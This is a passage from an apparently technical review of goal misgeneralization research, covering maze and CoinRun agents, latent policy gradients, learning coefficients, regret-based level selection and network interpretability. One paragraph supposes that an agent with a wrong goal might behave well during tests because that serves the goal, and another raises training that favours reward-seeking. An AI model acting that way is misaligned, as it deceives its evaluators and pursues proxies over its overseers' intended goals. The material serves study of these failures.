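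Uncertainty about an agent's beliefs also makes its behaviour hard to predict. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works in its training population. Doctors want to use it for new patients whose blood pressure another drug holds fixed. The paper constructs two models of the world that agree on everything in the training data. In one, treatment 1 succeeds in 80% of the new patients and treatment 0 in 20%, while in the other, treatment 1 succeeds in 40% and treatment 0 in 80%. Nobody can tell from the AI's past behaviour which model it has learned, or therefore predict its choice, even if its goal is known and correct.

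In this example, past behavior shows that the advantage the AI expects from treatment 1 lies between −0.4 and 0.8. Without that evidence, it could lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Data from several environments can narrow the range further. If we know only that the environment has changed in some way, the range returns to −1 to 1.

The range also widens if the AI may have learned a proxy for health. If the proxy agrees at least 90% of the time when a patient is healthy, the limits become −0.64 and 0.82. Without any assumption about how the proxy relates to health, behavior again provides no information about the choice. This is a problem for anyone testing for goal misgeneralization, because they are usually trying to find out how the proxy relates to the intended goal.

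In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call a training environment ambiguous between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies in every training distribution. They prove that if training in such an environment may produce any agent that is optimal on those distributions, it may produce one that misgeneralizes wherever pursuing one goal leads to very poor results by the standard of the other.

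The lemma follows almost directly from its assumptions and shows only that an agent may learn the wrong goal. Real training algorithms favor some solutions over others, so the lemma does not show how often this happens. It does imply that if the training levels are ambiguous, perfect performance on them is no evidence that the agent has the intended goal, however many it solves.

New levels can provide evidence of an agent's goal only if its behavior there reflects that goal. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the wrong goal might behave well during a test because doing so serves that goal. Nothing suggests that a CoinRun agent does this, but the possibility is a reason to examine more capable systems' internal activations as well as their behavior.

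## What decides which goal is learned: features, random seeds and training order

Researchers have trained small maze agents hundreds of times to find out what decides which goal an agent learns when training rewards several goals equally. They varied the random seed, the features of the goal and the order of training.

### Color channels and random seeds

In Maze II, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated why and first found a flaw in the test. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels and then shrinks the image to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels, the shrinking erased the line about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The agent's apparent preference for yellow may come partly from levels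 where it couldn't see the line.

They built a simpler 5-by-5 maze with no dead ends, pure colors and objects that stay visible. A training run took about 40 minutes instead of 40 hours, so they could train 100 agents per experiment that differed only in their random seed, which sets both the network's initial weights and its training levels. Each agent then played 1,000 new levels. Trained agents needed 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moves at random.

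Even when the line was visible, most of the 100 agents still strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, although several had no preference. But when the experimenters replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem.

This is probably because the network receives each picture as three separate grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel. If it uses the green channel, a red line hardly registers, so the agent goes for the yellow gem and seems to care about color. A green line and a yellow gem both show up in the green channel, so an agent using the same channel can also pick the line and seem to care about shape.

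Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. Many had no strong preference, and the rest split about evenly between red and green. An agent's choice between the two lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how often it preferred a yellow gem to a red line. The agents differed only in their random seeds, so much of what looked like a goal was due to chance.

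The channel explanation is incomplete, however. Another 100 agents learned to reach a red line on a black background, which is visible only in the red channel. Since they could use only that channel, they should all have made the same choice between a yellow line and a red gem, but about half went for each. Ramanauskas and Şimşek say they can't explain this.

Some behaviors were also very rare. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. Someone who trained five or ten agents would probably never see that behavior, and might mistake it for the normal result if they did.

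### Shape, color and earlier goals

Real systems usually go through several rounds of training with different objectives. Brown and Young studied a small version of this in 8-by-8 mazes, where each cell is a wall with probability 0.2. Each maze contains one goal object, which is black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus or ring, so there are 12 possible goals. Reaching the object gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and every other step gives a reward of -0.1.

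They trained one agent on each of the 12 goals for 3 million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy for another 3 million steps on a second goal, one for each of the eight red and black objects. This gave 108 agents, 12 with one stage of training and 96 with two. For the mathematical model described below, they added 190 agents from training runs with distractors, which are objects that don't affect the reward, for a total of 298.

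Each agent then had to choose between two objects, in all 276 pairs that can be made from 24 objects. These included a new color and two new shapes. The experimenters ran 100 episodes per pair and summarized the choices with Elo scores, the system used to rate chess players. If objects A and B have scores $V_A$ and $V_B$, the agent should choose A with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(V_A - V_B)/400}}$$

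A 100-point lead means choosing A 64% of the time. The experimenters got their 89.73% figure for held-out pairs by fitting the scores to three quarters of the pairs and testing them on the rest, leaving out near-ties.

Averaging the scores over all objects that share a feature shows how strongly an agent prefers that feature. Shape usually mattered more than color. The cross had the strongest effect and black the weakest. The walls are also black, which probably makes that color a poor guide to where the goal is.

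Goals from the first stage also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even after 3 million steps in which neither feature was rewarded. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross developed a stronger preference for red, but a much weaker preference for crosses than an agent trained only on the red cross.

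Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned to expect food when a bell rings learns little about a light that later comes on with the bell, because the bell already predicts the food. Brown and Young based their model partly on a theory of this kind of learning.

Maze II tested only one pair of colors and one pair of shapes, so its color preference doesn't necessarily contradict the importance of shape. In Brown and Young's mazes, whether an agent followed color or shape also depended on the particular features. The agent trained on a red cross mostly followed the shape, while the agent trained on a red diamond mostly followed the color. The images also differed. Brown and Young's red, blue and green each use a single channel, while the yellow in Maze II uses two. Their objects fill cells of 16 by 16 pixels, while an object in the largest Maze II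 levels covers at most four pixels. So it makes little sense to ask whether these networks prefer color or shape in general.

### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those ten numbers.

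An object is described by a list $\phi$ of ten zeros and ones, one entry for each color and shape. A red cross has a 1 for red, a 1 for cross and zeros elsewhere. If $w$ is the list of ten latent variables, the value of an object to the agent is

$$V(\phi) = \phi \cdot S w$$

The saliency matrix $S$ is a 10-by-10 table of numbers that determines how quickly the agent learns to value each feature, and how much learning about one feature changes the value of another. All agents have the same $S$. The preference function turns values into behavior. In a maze where the goal $g$ is the only object, the agent reaches it with probability

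$$P = \frac{e^{V(\phi_g)}}{1 + e^{V(\phi_g)}}$$

A value of 0 gives a 50% probability, and a value of 5 gives 99.3%. With two objects, each gets a weight of $e^V$, and reaching neither gets a weight of 1.

The simulated training raises $P$, plus a bonus for staying somewhat random:

$$J = P + \tau\,[-P \ln P - (1-P)\ln(1-P)]$$

The part in brackets is the entropy, which is largest when $P$ is one half. The number $\tau$ controls the size of the entropy bonus, which keeps the agent from becoming completely certain to reach its goal.

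To see how training changes $w$, we need the slope of $J$. By the chain rule, it is the product of three parts:

- $dJ/dP = 1 + \tau \ln\frac{1-P}{P} = 1 - \tau V$, because $\frac{1-P}{P} = e^{-V}$
- $dP/dV = P(1-P)$
- $dV/dw = S^T \phi_g$

Multiplying them gives

$$\nabla_w J = (1 - \tau V)\,P(1-P)\,S^T\phi_g$$

The first two parts are ordinary numbers, so training on a goal can only move $w$ back and forth along the direction $S^T\phi_g$. It stops moving when $V = 1/\tau$, which is therefore the target value for the goal. All the settings of $w$ that give the goal this value form a hyperplane, the equivalent of a flat surface in ten dimensions. Since $S^T\phi_g$ is perpendicular to the hyperplane, training takes $w$ to the nearest point on it. This is called a projection, and the formula is

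$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{1/\tau - V_{\text{old}}(\phi_g)}{\lVert S^T\phi_g\rVert^2}\; S^T\phi_g$$

The fraction is the value the goal still lacks, divided by the squared length of the direction of travel.

As an example, let $S$ be the identity matrix, so that each latent variable is the value of one feature. Let the target value be 5 and let every latent variable start at 0. The agent first trains on a red cross. The value of the red cross must rise by 5, and the squared length of a list with two ones is 2, so red and cross each gain 2.5. The agent then trains on a red ring, which already has a value of 2.5 because it is red. Red and ring each gain half of the missing 2.5.

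| | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After training on a red cross | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| After training on a red ring | 3.75 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 6.25 | 5 |

The agent still prefers the red cross to the ring, by 6.25 to 5, and would choose it about 78% of the time. Training on the ring made the red cross more attractive because it raised the value of red. The ring feature gained only 1.25, half of what it would have gained without the earlier training.

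If the second goal had been a blue ring, blue and ring would each have gained 2.5, and both goals would be worth 5 whichever was trained first. Brown and Young found a similar pattern in real agents, where training order had strong effects only when the two goals shared a feature.

Multiplying the fitted matrix $S$ by its transpose gives a measure of how strongly each feature drives generalization: 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for plus and ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Because red is weaker than cross but stronger than diamond, these results imply that an agent that starts from zero will put about two thirds of the value on the shape if trained on a red cross, but about 56% on the color if trained on a red diamond. This fits the behavior of the two agents that seemed to differ in whether they favored shape or color.

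The model has 57 adjustable numbers for all 298 agents together. To test it, Brown and Young compared it with alternatives, using a loss (the KL divergence) that is 0 when the predicted probabilities match the observed ones exactly:

| Prediction based on | Loss |
|---|---|
| Equal chances for every outcome | 0.368 |
| The last training stage only | 0.204 |
| All stages, ignoring their order | 0.153 |
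| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Separate scores fitted to each agent's own choices | 0.092 |

Knowing about the earlier stage helps a lot to predict an agent's goal, but knowing which stage came first adds very little. One reason may be that in half of the two-stage runs without distractors, the goals shared no feature, so the order should hardly matter. Brown and Young also suspect that their model doesn't fully capture the effects of order. The model does carry over to new kinds of training. Fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted two-stage agents with a loss of 0.185, compared with 0.378 for equal chances.

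The experiments used only one kind of maze, one small convolutional network, one training algorithm and at most two training stages. Earlier research had found that convolutional networks tend to classify objects by shape, so other architectures might rely on different features. The experiments also included only one agent per training history. Given how much the seed mattered in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's work, a second red-diamond agent might well follow shape. The averages over many agents are more reliable than any single case.

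### Simple policies first

The saliency matrix shows that these networks learn crosses more readily than diamonds, but it doesn't explain why. One old idea is that training favors simple goals. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post from 2022, proposed that a simple goal needs fewer of the network's parameters to have particular values, so more parameter settings produce it and training is more likely to find one. A commenter replied that the order in which an agent learns things might matter more.

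Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, developed a version of this idea that they could measure. They used a simplified cheese-in-the-corner maze, an open grid of 11 by 11 squares with no inner walls. In their main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of training levels and in a random square in the other 60%. The mouse typically went through three phases:

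1. It moves up or left with equal probability, wherever the cheese is.
2. It heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if that is on a shortest route.
3. It takes a shortest path to the cheese.

The policy stayed nearly the same for long periods and then changed quickly. Stopping training in the second phase would have produced a mouse that competently pursues the corner. The mouse took a long time to learn the better policy even though the reward distinguished the two goals, unlike in the original CoinRun experiment. A mouse that only moves up and left can reach the cheese in about 29% of the levels with random positions, so the second-phase mouse received no reward in roughly 42% of all its training levels.

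To explain this, Elliott and colleagues measured the complexity of each policy with the local learning coefficient (LLC), or $\lambda$. Near a trained network, the volume of parameter settings with regret within a small amount $\epsilon$ of the network's own shrinks roughly in proportion to $\epsilon^\lambda$ as $\epsilon$ shrinks. For example, if a network has two parameters and the extra regret is $w_1^2$, the second parameter can take any value. In this case $\lambda$ is 1/2, and reducing $\epsilon$ to a quarter halves the volume. If the extra regret is $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, then $\lambda$ is 1 and the volume falls to a quarter. A low LLC means that many parameter settings do equally well, which is what the forum post means by a simple goal.

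The theory concerns an idealized learner that assigns probabilities to policies and updates them after every episode. After $n$ episodes, it favors the kind of policy with the lowest value of

$$F \approx nG + \lambda \ln n$$

where $G$ is the policy's average regret. Regret counts in proportion to $n$ but complexity only in proportion to its logarithm, so a simple policy with higher regret can win at first and lose later. The change comes when

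$$\frac{n}{\ln n} = \frac{\text{difference in } \lambda}{\text{difference in } G}$$

For instance, if the better policy's LLC is 203 higher and its regret is 0.1 lower, the learner switches to it after about 20,000 episodes. If its regret is only 0.01 lower, the switch takes about 250,000 episodes. If the two policies have exactly the same regret in training, then by this formula the learner never switches from the simpler one, no matter how many levels it sees.

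Real agents instead adjust their weights step by step, and nobody has worked out exactly how that process relates to the idealized one. The proof also needs a condition that holds when actions have predictable results but fails in most environments with chance events. Elliott and colleagues therefore treated the theory as a source of predictions that regret should fall in sudden steps and that complexity should rise at the same moments.

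As expected, the average estimated LLC over 25 training runs rose from 28.42 in the first phase to 126.17 in the second and 328.69 in the third. This supports the idea that agents learn simple policies before complex ones, but it doesn't yet make it possible to predict a goal in advance, because estimating the LLC requires a network to measure. The estimates also come from training in which the goals were not tied.

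Whether the mouse learned the proxy goal of reaching the corner also depended on the discount factor, which has nothing to do with where the cheese is. The experimenters chose 0.98 for these runs because it most often produced all three phases. At 0.99, with the cheese distributed in the same way, the mouse skipped the corner phase and learned from the first phase to seek the cheese directly.

### Differences that behavior does not show

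The LLC gives one number for a whole network. A follow-up paper, *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026), measures how individual layers respond to particular starting positions. A susceptibility is roughly the rate at which the complexity of one part of the network would change if a given starting position became more common in training. It is positive if that part would become more complex.

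In the third phase, the mouse takes shortest paths in every direction, so its behavior looks symmetrical, but the susceptibilities are not symmetrical early in the phase. They form two groups, one for positions from which the old corner-seeking policy would also have found the cheese and one for all other positions. As training continues, the groups move closer together and the susceptibilities become about seven times smaller on average, although the policy hardly changes. The LLC also falls. Training apparently keeps simplifying the network even when its behavior has almost no room left to improve.

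There is only weak evidence that the network kept its old corner-seeking routine and added a new one for the other positions. In a separate set of runs, Elliott and colleagues compared mice that skipped the corner phase with mice that went through it. The susceptibilities at the end of training differed, but mostly because the mice that skipped the phase had spent longer simplifying the final policy. In another test, the experimenters altered the network's activations to see how easily they could turn the mouse away from the cheese. If the asymmetry were left over from the corner phase, it should have been larger in mice that had gone through that phase, but it was smaller.

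Networks also developed asymmetries when the cheese was equally likely to be anywhere. Early in training, 79.2% of 101 networks treated one or two of the four main directions differently from the rest, and the favored directions varied between runs. The experimenters fixed the initial weights, varied only the randomness during training, and found that the initial weights had the stronger influence. The color-and-shape experiments could not separate these two causes because each seed changed both. In the cheese experiments, though, the initial weights affected how the network represented a correct policy, not which goal it pursued.

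These results all come from one small grid, where researchers can calculate the regret exactly from all 14,520 starting positions. In larger environments, they would have to estimate it by running the agent many times, so susceptibilities would take much more computation.

The method did identify training levels that affected whether the mouse learned to go straight to the cheese. In the first phase, the mouse ignores what it sees, and most positions from which it can't reach the cheese have susceptibilities close to zero. The exceptions are levels where the mouse starts on the top row with the cheese just below the corner, or in the left column with the cheese just to the right of the corner. In these levels, moving only up and left leaves the mouse one step away from the cheese. When Elliott and colleagues removed them from training, the share of runs that ever learned to go straight to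 the cheese fell from 91.4% to 67.0%. Removing the mirror-image levels near the opposite corner left the share at 89.0%, not significantly different from 91.4%.

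## Which training levels prevent goal misgeneralization

Adding the right training levels, sometimes only a few, can help an agent learn the intended goal, and removing certain levels can keep it from doing so.

Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents on sets of levels with different shares of randomly placed coins. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent ran past the coin at test far less often than when none did, and larger shares reduced this behavior further. They did not try shares between zero and 2%.

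Shah and colleagues instead varied how far the coin could be from the end. In one condition, the coin was 80%, 90% or 100% of the way along the level, with equal probability. On average over ten random seeds, the resulting agents went for coins anywhere in the level, even though no training coin had been in the first 80%. So the training levels did not have to include every place where the coin might later appear.

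Adding more levels with the coin at the end does not have this effect, because running right earns full reward in all of them. Shah and colleagues drew on almost 100 million levels, about a thousand times as many as Langosco and colleagues used, and the agent that always found the coin at the end still ran past it when it was elsewhere. By comparison, 2% of Langosco and colleagues' 100,000 levels is only about 2,000. (The two groups used different training algorithms, so this comparison is rough.)

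Mazes need more variety than CoinRun levels to prevent goal misgeneralization. In Maze I, Langosco and colleagues let the cheese appear anywhere within a region in the upper right corner and widened that region step by step. The mouse got better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze, but it kept using the corner as a proxy until the region was quite large. The difference from CoinRun may come from the layout. A CoinRun character starts at the far left, so it can reach the coin by running right until the coin appears, but a mouse that heads for the upper right before looking for cheese succeeds only if the cheese is near that corner.

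All these fixes required designers to know what to vary. Shah and colleagues consider this the main difficulty with diverse training, because designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of diversity before deployment. They cite an image classifier that was more likely to classify a skin lesion as malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. Designers could easily have randomized the rulers if they had anticipated the problem. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore studied whether an algorithm can find the corrective levels when the proxy isn't specified.

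### Why rare corrections can fail

Their theory starts from regret. If $V^R(\pi;\theta)$ is the return that policy $\pi$ can expect in level $\theta$ under the intended goal $R$, its regret is

$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

A level is tied, or non-distinguishing, if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has zero regret. A level is $C$-distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy goal has regret greater than $C$.

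The words "at least one" matter in some mazes. If walls cut off the corner, no policy can reach it, so every policy does equally well on the proxy, including one that never goes near the cheese. The level therefore counts as distinguishing, even though a mouse that happens to find the cheese loses no reward. If walls cut off the cheese instead, every policy earns zero reward and the level is tied, wherever the cheese is.

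The share of $C$-distinguishing levels rises from $\alpha$ in training to $\beta$ in deployment, and all other levels are tied. The dangerous case is $\alpha$ close to 0 and $\beta$ close to 1.

Ordinary reinforcement learning is meant to maximize the average return over the training levels, but it rarely finds the best policy. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest amount by which the trained policy's average return may fall short of the best possible average, with returns scaled between 0 and 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, training may produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls short of the best deployment return by more than $\beta C$.

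The proof constructs such a policy. It pursues the proxy in every level, and in distinguishing levels it does so in a way that loses more than $C$. By definition, it loses nothing in tied levels. It loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level, and these make up a share $\alpha$ of training, so its average training loss is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. In deployment, it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of the levels.

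Suppose that 1% of training levels have the cheese away from the corner and that reaching the cheese gives a reward of 1, ignoring the discount. A mouse that always goes to the corner gets an average reward of 0.99, while a perfect mouse gets 1. If training can stop at any policy within 0.02 of the best average, it can stop at the corner-seeking mouse, which will get no reward in deployment if the cheese is away from the corner in every level there. At a discount factor of 0.999, a mouse that takes ten unnecessary steps on the way to every piece of cheese also loses about 1% of its reward, so removing those steps would raise the average about as much as correcting the goal.

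This theorem extends Friedl and colleagues' lemma from exact ties to near ties. Like the lemma, it leaves out inductive bias, so it shows only that a bad outcome is possible. A designer also can't use it to work out what share of distinguishing levels is enough, since nobody knows $\varepsilon$ in advance for a real training run.

### Training against the worst levels

The alternative is to judge a policy by its worst levels. An adversary, which here is an algorithm that chooses training levels, looks for the distribution of levels $\Lambda$ where the policy has the most regret. Training then looks for the policy that minimizes this maximum:

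$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{\Lambda}\; G^R(\pi;\Lambda)$$

This objective is minimax expected regret. In the example, if the adversary always chooses levels with the cheese away from the corner, the corner-seeking mouse's regret rises from 0.01 to 1. A mouse within 0.02 of the minimax optimum must have a regret of at most 0.02 in every possible level, because the adversary could choose that level every time.

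Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in deployment, whatever the deployment distribution is. A policy's regret in deployment can't exceed its regret on the adversary's distribution, because the adversary could have chosen the deployment distribution. The smallest achievable maximum regret is zero, because a policy that can see the whole level can act optimally in each one. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a deployment regret of at most $\varepsilon$.

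If the adversary finds only a distribution within $\delta$ of the worst, the bound becomes $\varepsilon + \delta$. Conversely, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal on every distribution must be within $\varepsilon$ of the minimax optimum. The guarantee limits how far a policy falls below the best possible return. However, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that this kind of measure can't distinguish a suboptimal result from a catastrophic one.

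The theorem is weaker if the agent can't see the whole level. For example, two levels might look identical but have cheese behind the left door in one and the right door in the other. A mouse that can open only one door can do no better than guess, which gives it a regret of 0.5 in each level, so the minimax optimum is 0.5 rather than zero. A mouse can meet that standard even if it ignores the cheese half the time in levels where it can see everything.

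*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) describes how learning stagnates once the agent's regret is down to the bound on all levels, because the adversary then samples only levels where regret can't fall any further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining the objective along the lines of that paper could solve this.

Having the adversary pick the levels where the agent earns the least works badly, because these include unsolvable levels, where no agent can earn anything. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried it in the cheese-in-the-corner maze, unsolvable levels filled about 80% of the adversary's collection for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the levels from the ordinary tied generator. The trained agents performed badly even with the cheese in the corner. An adversary that picks levels by regret avoids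 this problem because regret is zero in an unsolvable level.

### How the algorithms choose levels

No algorithm can search all possible levels for the worst ones, so practical methods approximate the adversary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three PPO-based training methods that differ in which levels they use.

Domain randomization, the usual method, draws a new batch of levels from the training mixture, has the agent play them, and trains it on the results. Distinguishing levels therefore make up a share $\alpha$ of the levels the agent plays.

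Prioritized level replay (PLR) keeps a buffer of levels, 4,096 in these experiments. It switches at random between two kinds of cycle:

1. It draws new levels from the training mixture and lets the agent play them without learning from them. It estimates the agent's regret in each and keeps the levels with the highest regret in the buffer.
2. It draws levels from the buffer, favoring those with high regret, trains the agent on them and updates their regret estimates.

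ACCEL, short for "adversarially compounding complexity by editing levels", adds a step after each training cycle. It makes 12 random changes to the levels the agent has just played, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting point. It then estimates the agent's regret in the new versions and adds those with high regret to the buffer.

Suppose one new level in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner. A corner-seeking mouse has almost no regret in the other 999 levels but a regret close to 1 in that one, so the level goes to the top of the buffer and the mouse trains on it repeatedly. With PLR, filling the buffer with such levels would take about four million draws. ACCEL can do it much faster by making near copies of the first few it finds. As the mouse learns to reach the cheese in these levels, its regret there falls and other levels replace them. Neither method requires anyone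 to identify the corner as the proxy.

Calculating regret requires the best achievable return, which is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried two estimators. Max-latest takes the highest return the agent has ever earned in a level and subtracts its current average return there. Oracle-latest subtracts the same average from the true maximum, which a separate program computes. In the cheese mazes, that program finds the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, it compares 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests. Few realistic tasks have such a program, so the oracle-latest results show what a method could achieve with perfect regret estimates, while the max-latest results represent current practice.

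### Results in three gridworlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the methods in mazes of 13 by 13 squares:

| Environment | Tied levels | Distinguishing levels | Share at which domain randomization succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese anywhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish on the same square | Cheese and dish placed separately | About 1% |
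| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the dish maze, the mouse earns reward only for reaching the cheese, but reaching either the cheese or the dish ends the episode. The proxy goal is to reach the dish. The experimenters varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% as baselines, then tested each agent on distinguishing levels.

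At shares below those in the table, domain randomization produced agents that did well on tied levels but badly on distinguishing ones. These agents also scored highly on the proxy, for example by reaching the corner or the dish, so they had misgeneralized rather than failed to navigate.

The regret-based methods mostly succeeded with fewer distinguishing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, all of them worked when 1% of training levels were distinguishing, and some worked at lower shares. ACCEL with the oracle was robust in all three environments at every share above zero, down to one distinguishing level in 100,000. PLR with max-latest was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods. As the theory predicts, the adversaries played distinguishing levels much more often than those levels occurred in the training mixture. They played them less often as the levels became rarer.

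Some policies from the regret-based methods still had blind spots, which were squares where the mouse failed to get the cheese. The experimenters found these by placing the cheese in 122 different squares of one maze, one at a time.

These thresholds depend on the setup. In the dish maze, the agent's input marks the dish's position in six layers and the cheese's in only one, to make the dish easier to learn. With one layer for each, even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. Adding layers for the dish made domain randomization much more likely to fail but had little effect on the regret-based methods. The theorem does not account for this effect of inductive bias, which may also help explain why 2% was enough in CoinRun while Cheese in the Corner needed about 10%.

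Longer training can also lower the threshold. In the dish maze, agents trained by domain randomization with 0.1% distinguishing levels gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps. At smaller shares, longer training helped less, and even after 1.5 billion steps the agents were less robust than those trained by most of the regret-based methods for 200 million. Extra computation therefore probably doesn't explain the advantage of those methods. They take about twice as long to run, because they also play levels just to score them, but domain randomization did not catch up even with more than seven times as many training steps.

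### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the max-latest estimator did worse than domain randomization because its estimate of the best possible return was inaccurate. A mouse that spends its time collecting keys is unlikely to do well by chance in a level with only three chests, so the highest return it has earned there may be far below what is possible.

For example, if the best route would open all three chests for a return of 2.9, but the mouse has never opened more than one and usually earns 0.9, its true regret is 2, while the max-latest estimate is close to zero. A lucky run in a level with ten chests can give that level a higher estimate. ACCEL then edits and multiplies the wrong levels, which is probably why the bad estimates hurt it more than they hurt PLR. ACCEL did well in the same environment when it used the oracle.

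*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) examines several scores that algorithms use in place of regret. One of them, MaxMC, closely resembles max-latest and needs the agent to attempt a level enough times for its best return so far to approach the true optimum. But the formula in *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) shows that MaxMC subtracts the critic's estimate of the return, not the return the agent actually earned. This could be a serious weakness. If a maze critic expects reward in an empty corner, as the CoinRun critic did at the end of a level without a coin, MaxMC will underestimate regret in the levels that would correct the mouse's goal.

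Positive value loss, another common score, averages how much better the agent does than the critic expected, counting worse-than-expected results as zero. A mouse that reaches the corner and finds no cheese therefore adds nothing to the score. A third option is learnability, $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate in a level. It is highest at a success rate of one half, which makes sense for teaching skills at the edge of an agent's ability. But a mouse that always goes to the corner has a success rate near zero when the cheese is elsewhere, so learnability is also near zero, although regret is at its maximum.

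*PACE* (2026) argues that even true regret is a flawed way to choose levels. It measures how much an agent could improve in theory, so an adversary that maximizes it tends to pick levels that are too hard for the agent to learn from yet. *PACE* instead scores a level by how much training on it changes the policy's parameters. This might still pick out distinguishing levels, since a mouse that expects cheese and finds none has something to learn. But a large change may not be toward the intended goal, so the score would need to be tested separately on levels with a proxy.

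### What the generator and the reward must get right

An adversary can only choose levels that it can reach. PLR can help only if the training mixture contains at least a few distinguishing levels. ACCEL has the same requirement unless its edits create such levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested how much the edits matter. In the main experiments, edits preserved a level's type, so edited copies of a distinguishing level were usually distinguishing too. In one variant, each edited level was distinguishing only with probability $\alpha$. This made it hard to produce more of the rare distinguishing levels, and performance fell. In another variant, edits could place the cheese anywhere, regardless of the training mixture. This version of ACCEL prevented goal misgeneralization even when the mixture contained no distinguishing levels, and it worked with both regret estimators.

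The reachable levels need not include every situation the agent will face. When the cheese could move only within a small region around the corner, the regret-based methods still multiplied those levels, and in some cases the mouse learned to find cheese anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization failed at every region size tested.

An adversary removes the need to know which feature is the proxy, but it can't vary a feature that the generator holds fixed, so someone still has to build a generator that can move the cheese. A search over lighting and skin color would not have revealed the skin-lesion classifier's reliance on rulers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest using simulators and learned world models to train on a very wide range of situations. If the goal and the proxy are tied in every available level, other methods are necessary, such as having the agent ask an expert in unfamiliar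 situations or giving it information about the goal beyond the reward.

They also argue that more capable AI should make better adversaries, which could find or create rare levels that current methods miss. If so, this defense would improve as the systems that need it become more dangerous. That seems plausible for finding such levels, but a better search would not make the reward more accurate.

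The theory assumes that the reward function is correct on distinguishing levels. These levels are often unusual, and unusual situations are where a designer is most likely to have made a mistake. Suppose one level in 1,000 contains poisoned cheese, and the reward function treats it like any other cheese. A mouse that avoids the poison has high regret under that reward function. Domain randomization would rarely train on this level, but a regret-maximizing adversary would select it often and so train the mouse to eat the poison. Even where the reward is correct, very varied training might favor reward-seeking over the intended goal, since no single feature of the levels predicts reward as reliably as the grader does.

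## Finding goals and plans inside trained networks

Watching an agent shows what it pursues only in the levels observed. The network's activations, the numbers it computes between the input image and the chosen action, might reveal more. Generated environments make activations easier to study because an experimenter can produce two levels that differ in only one way, such as the position of the cheese, and see which activations change.

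### Objects in a CoinRun network

In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined a CoinRun agent that failed only about 1 in 200 levels. They focused on its critic. Since the coin is the only reward, the critic's output is roughly the probability that the agent will finish the level.

To see what raises or lowers that estimate, they used attribution, which divides a network's output among the activations that produced it. If $a$ stands for the activations in one layer and $F(a)$ for the value that the rest of the network computes from them, the shares are

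$$a \odot \int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha a)\, d\alpha$$

The method scales all the activations from zero to their actual values, averages the output's sensitivity to each one along the way, and multiplies that average by the activation's value to get its share of the change in output. The shares add up to $F(a) - F(0)$.

Hilton and colleagues studied a layer with 32 channels. A channel is a grid of activations that shows where in the image the network has detected a certain pattern. They grouped the channels into a smaller number of features and matched many of these to objects in the game, such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. The features also explained some of the critic's mistakes. At one point the critic's estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for a single time step because the network misidentified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin.

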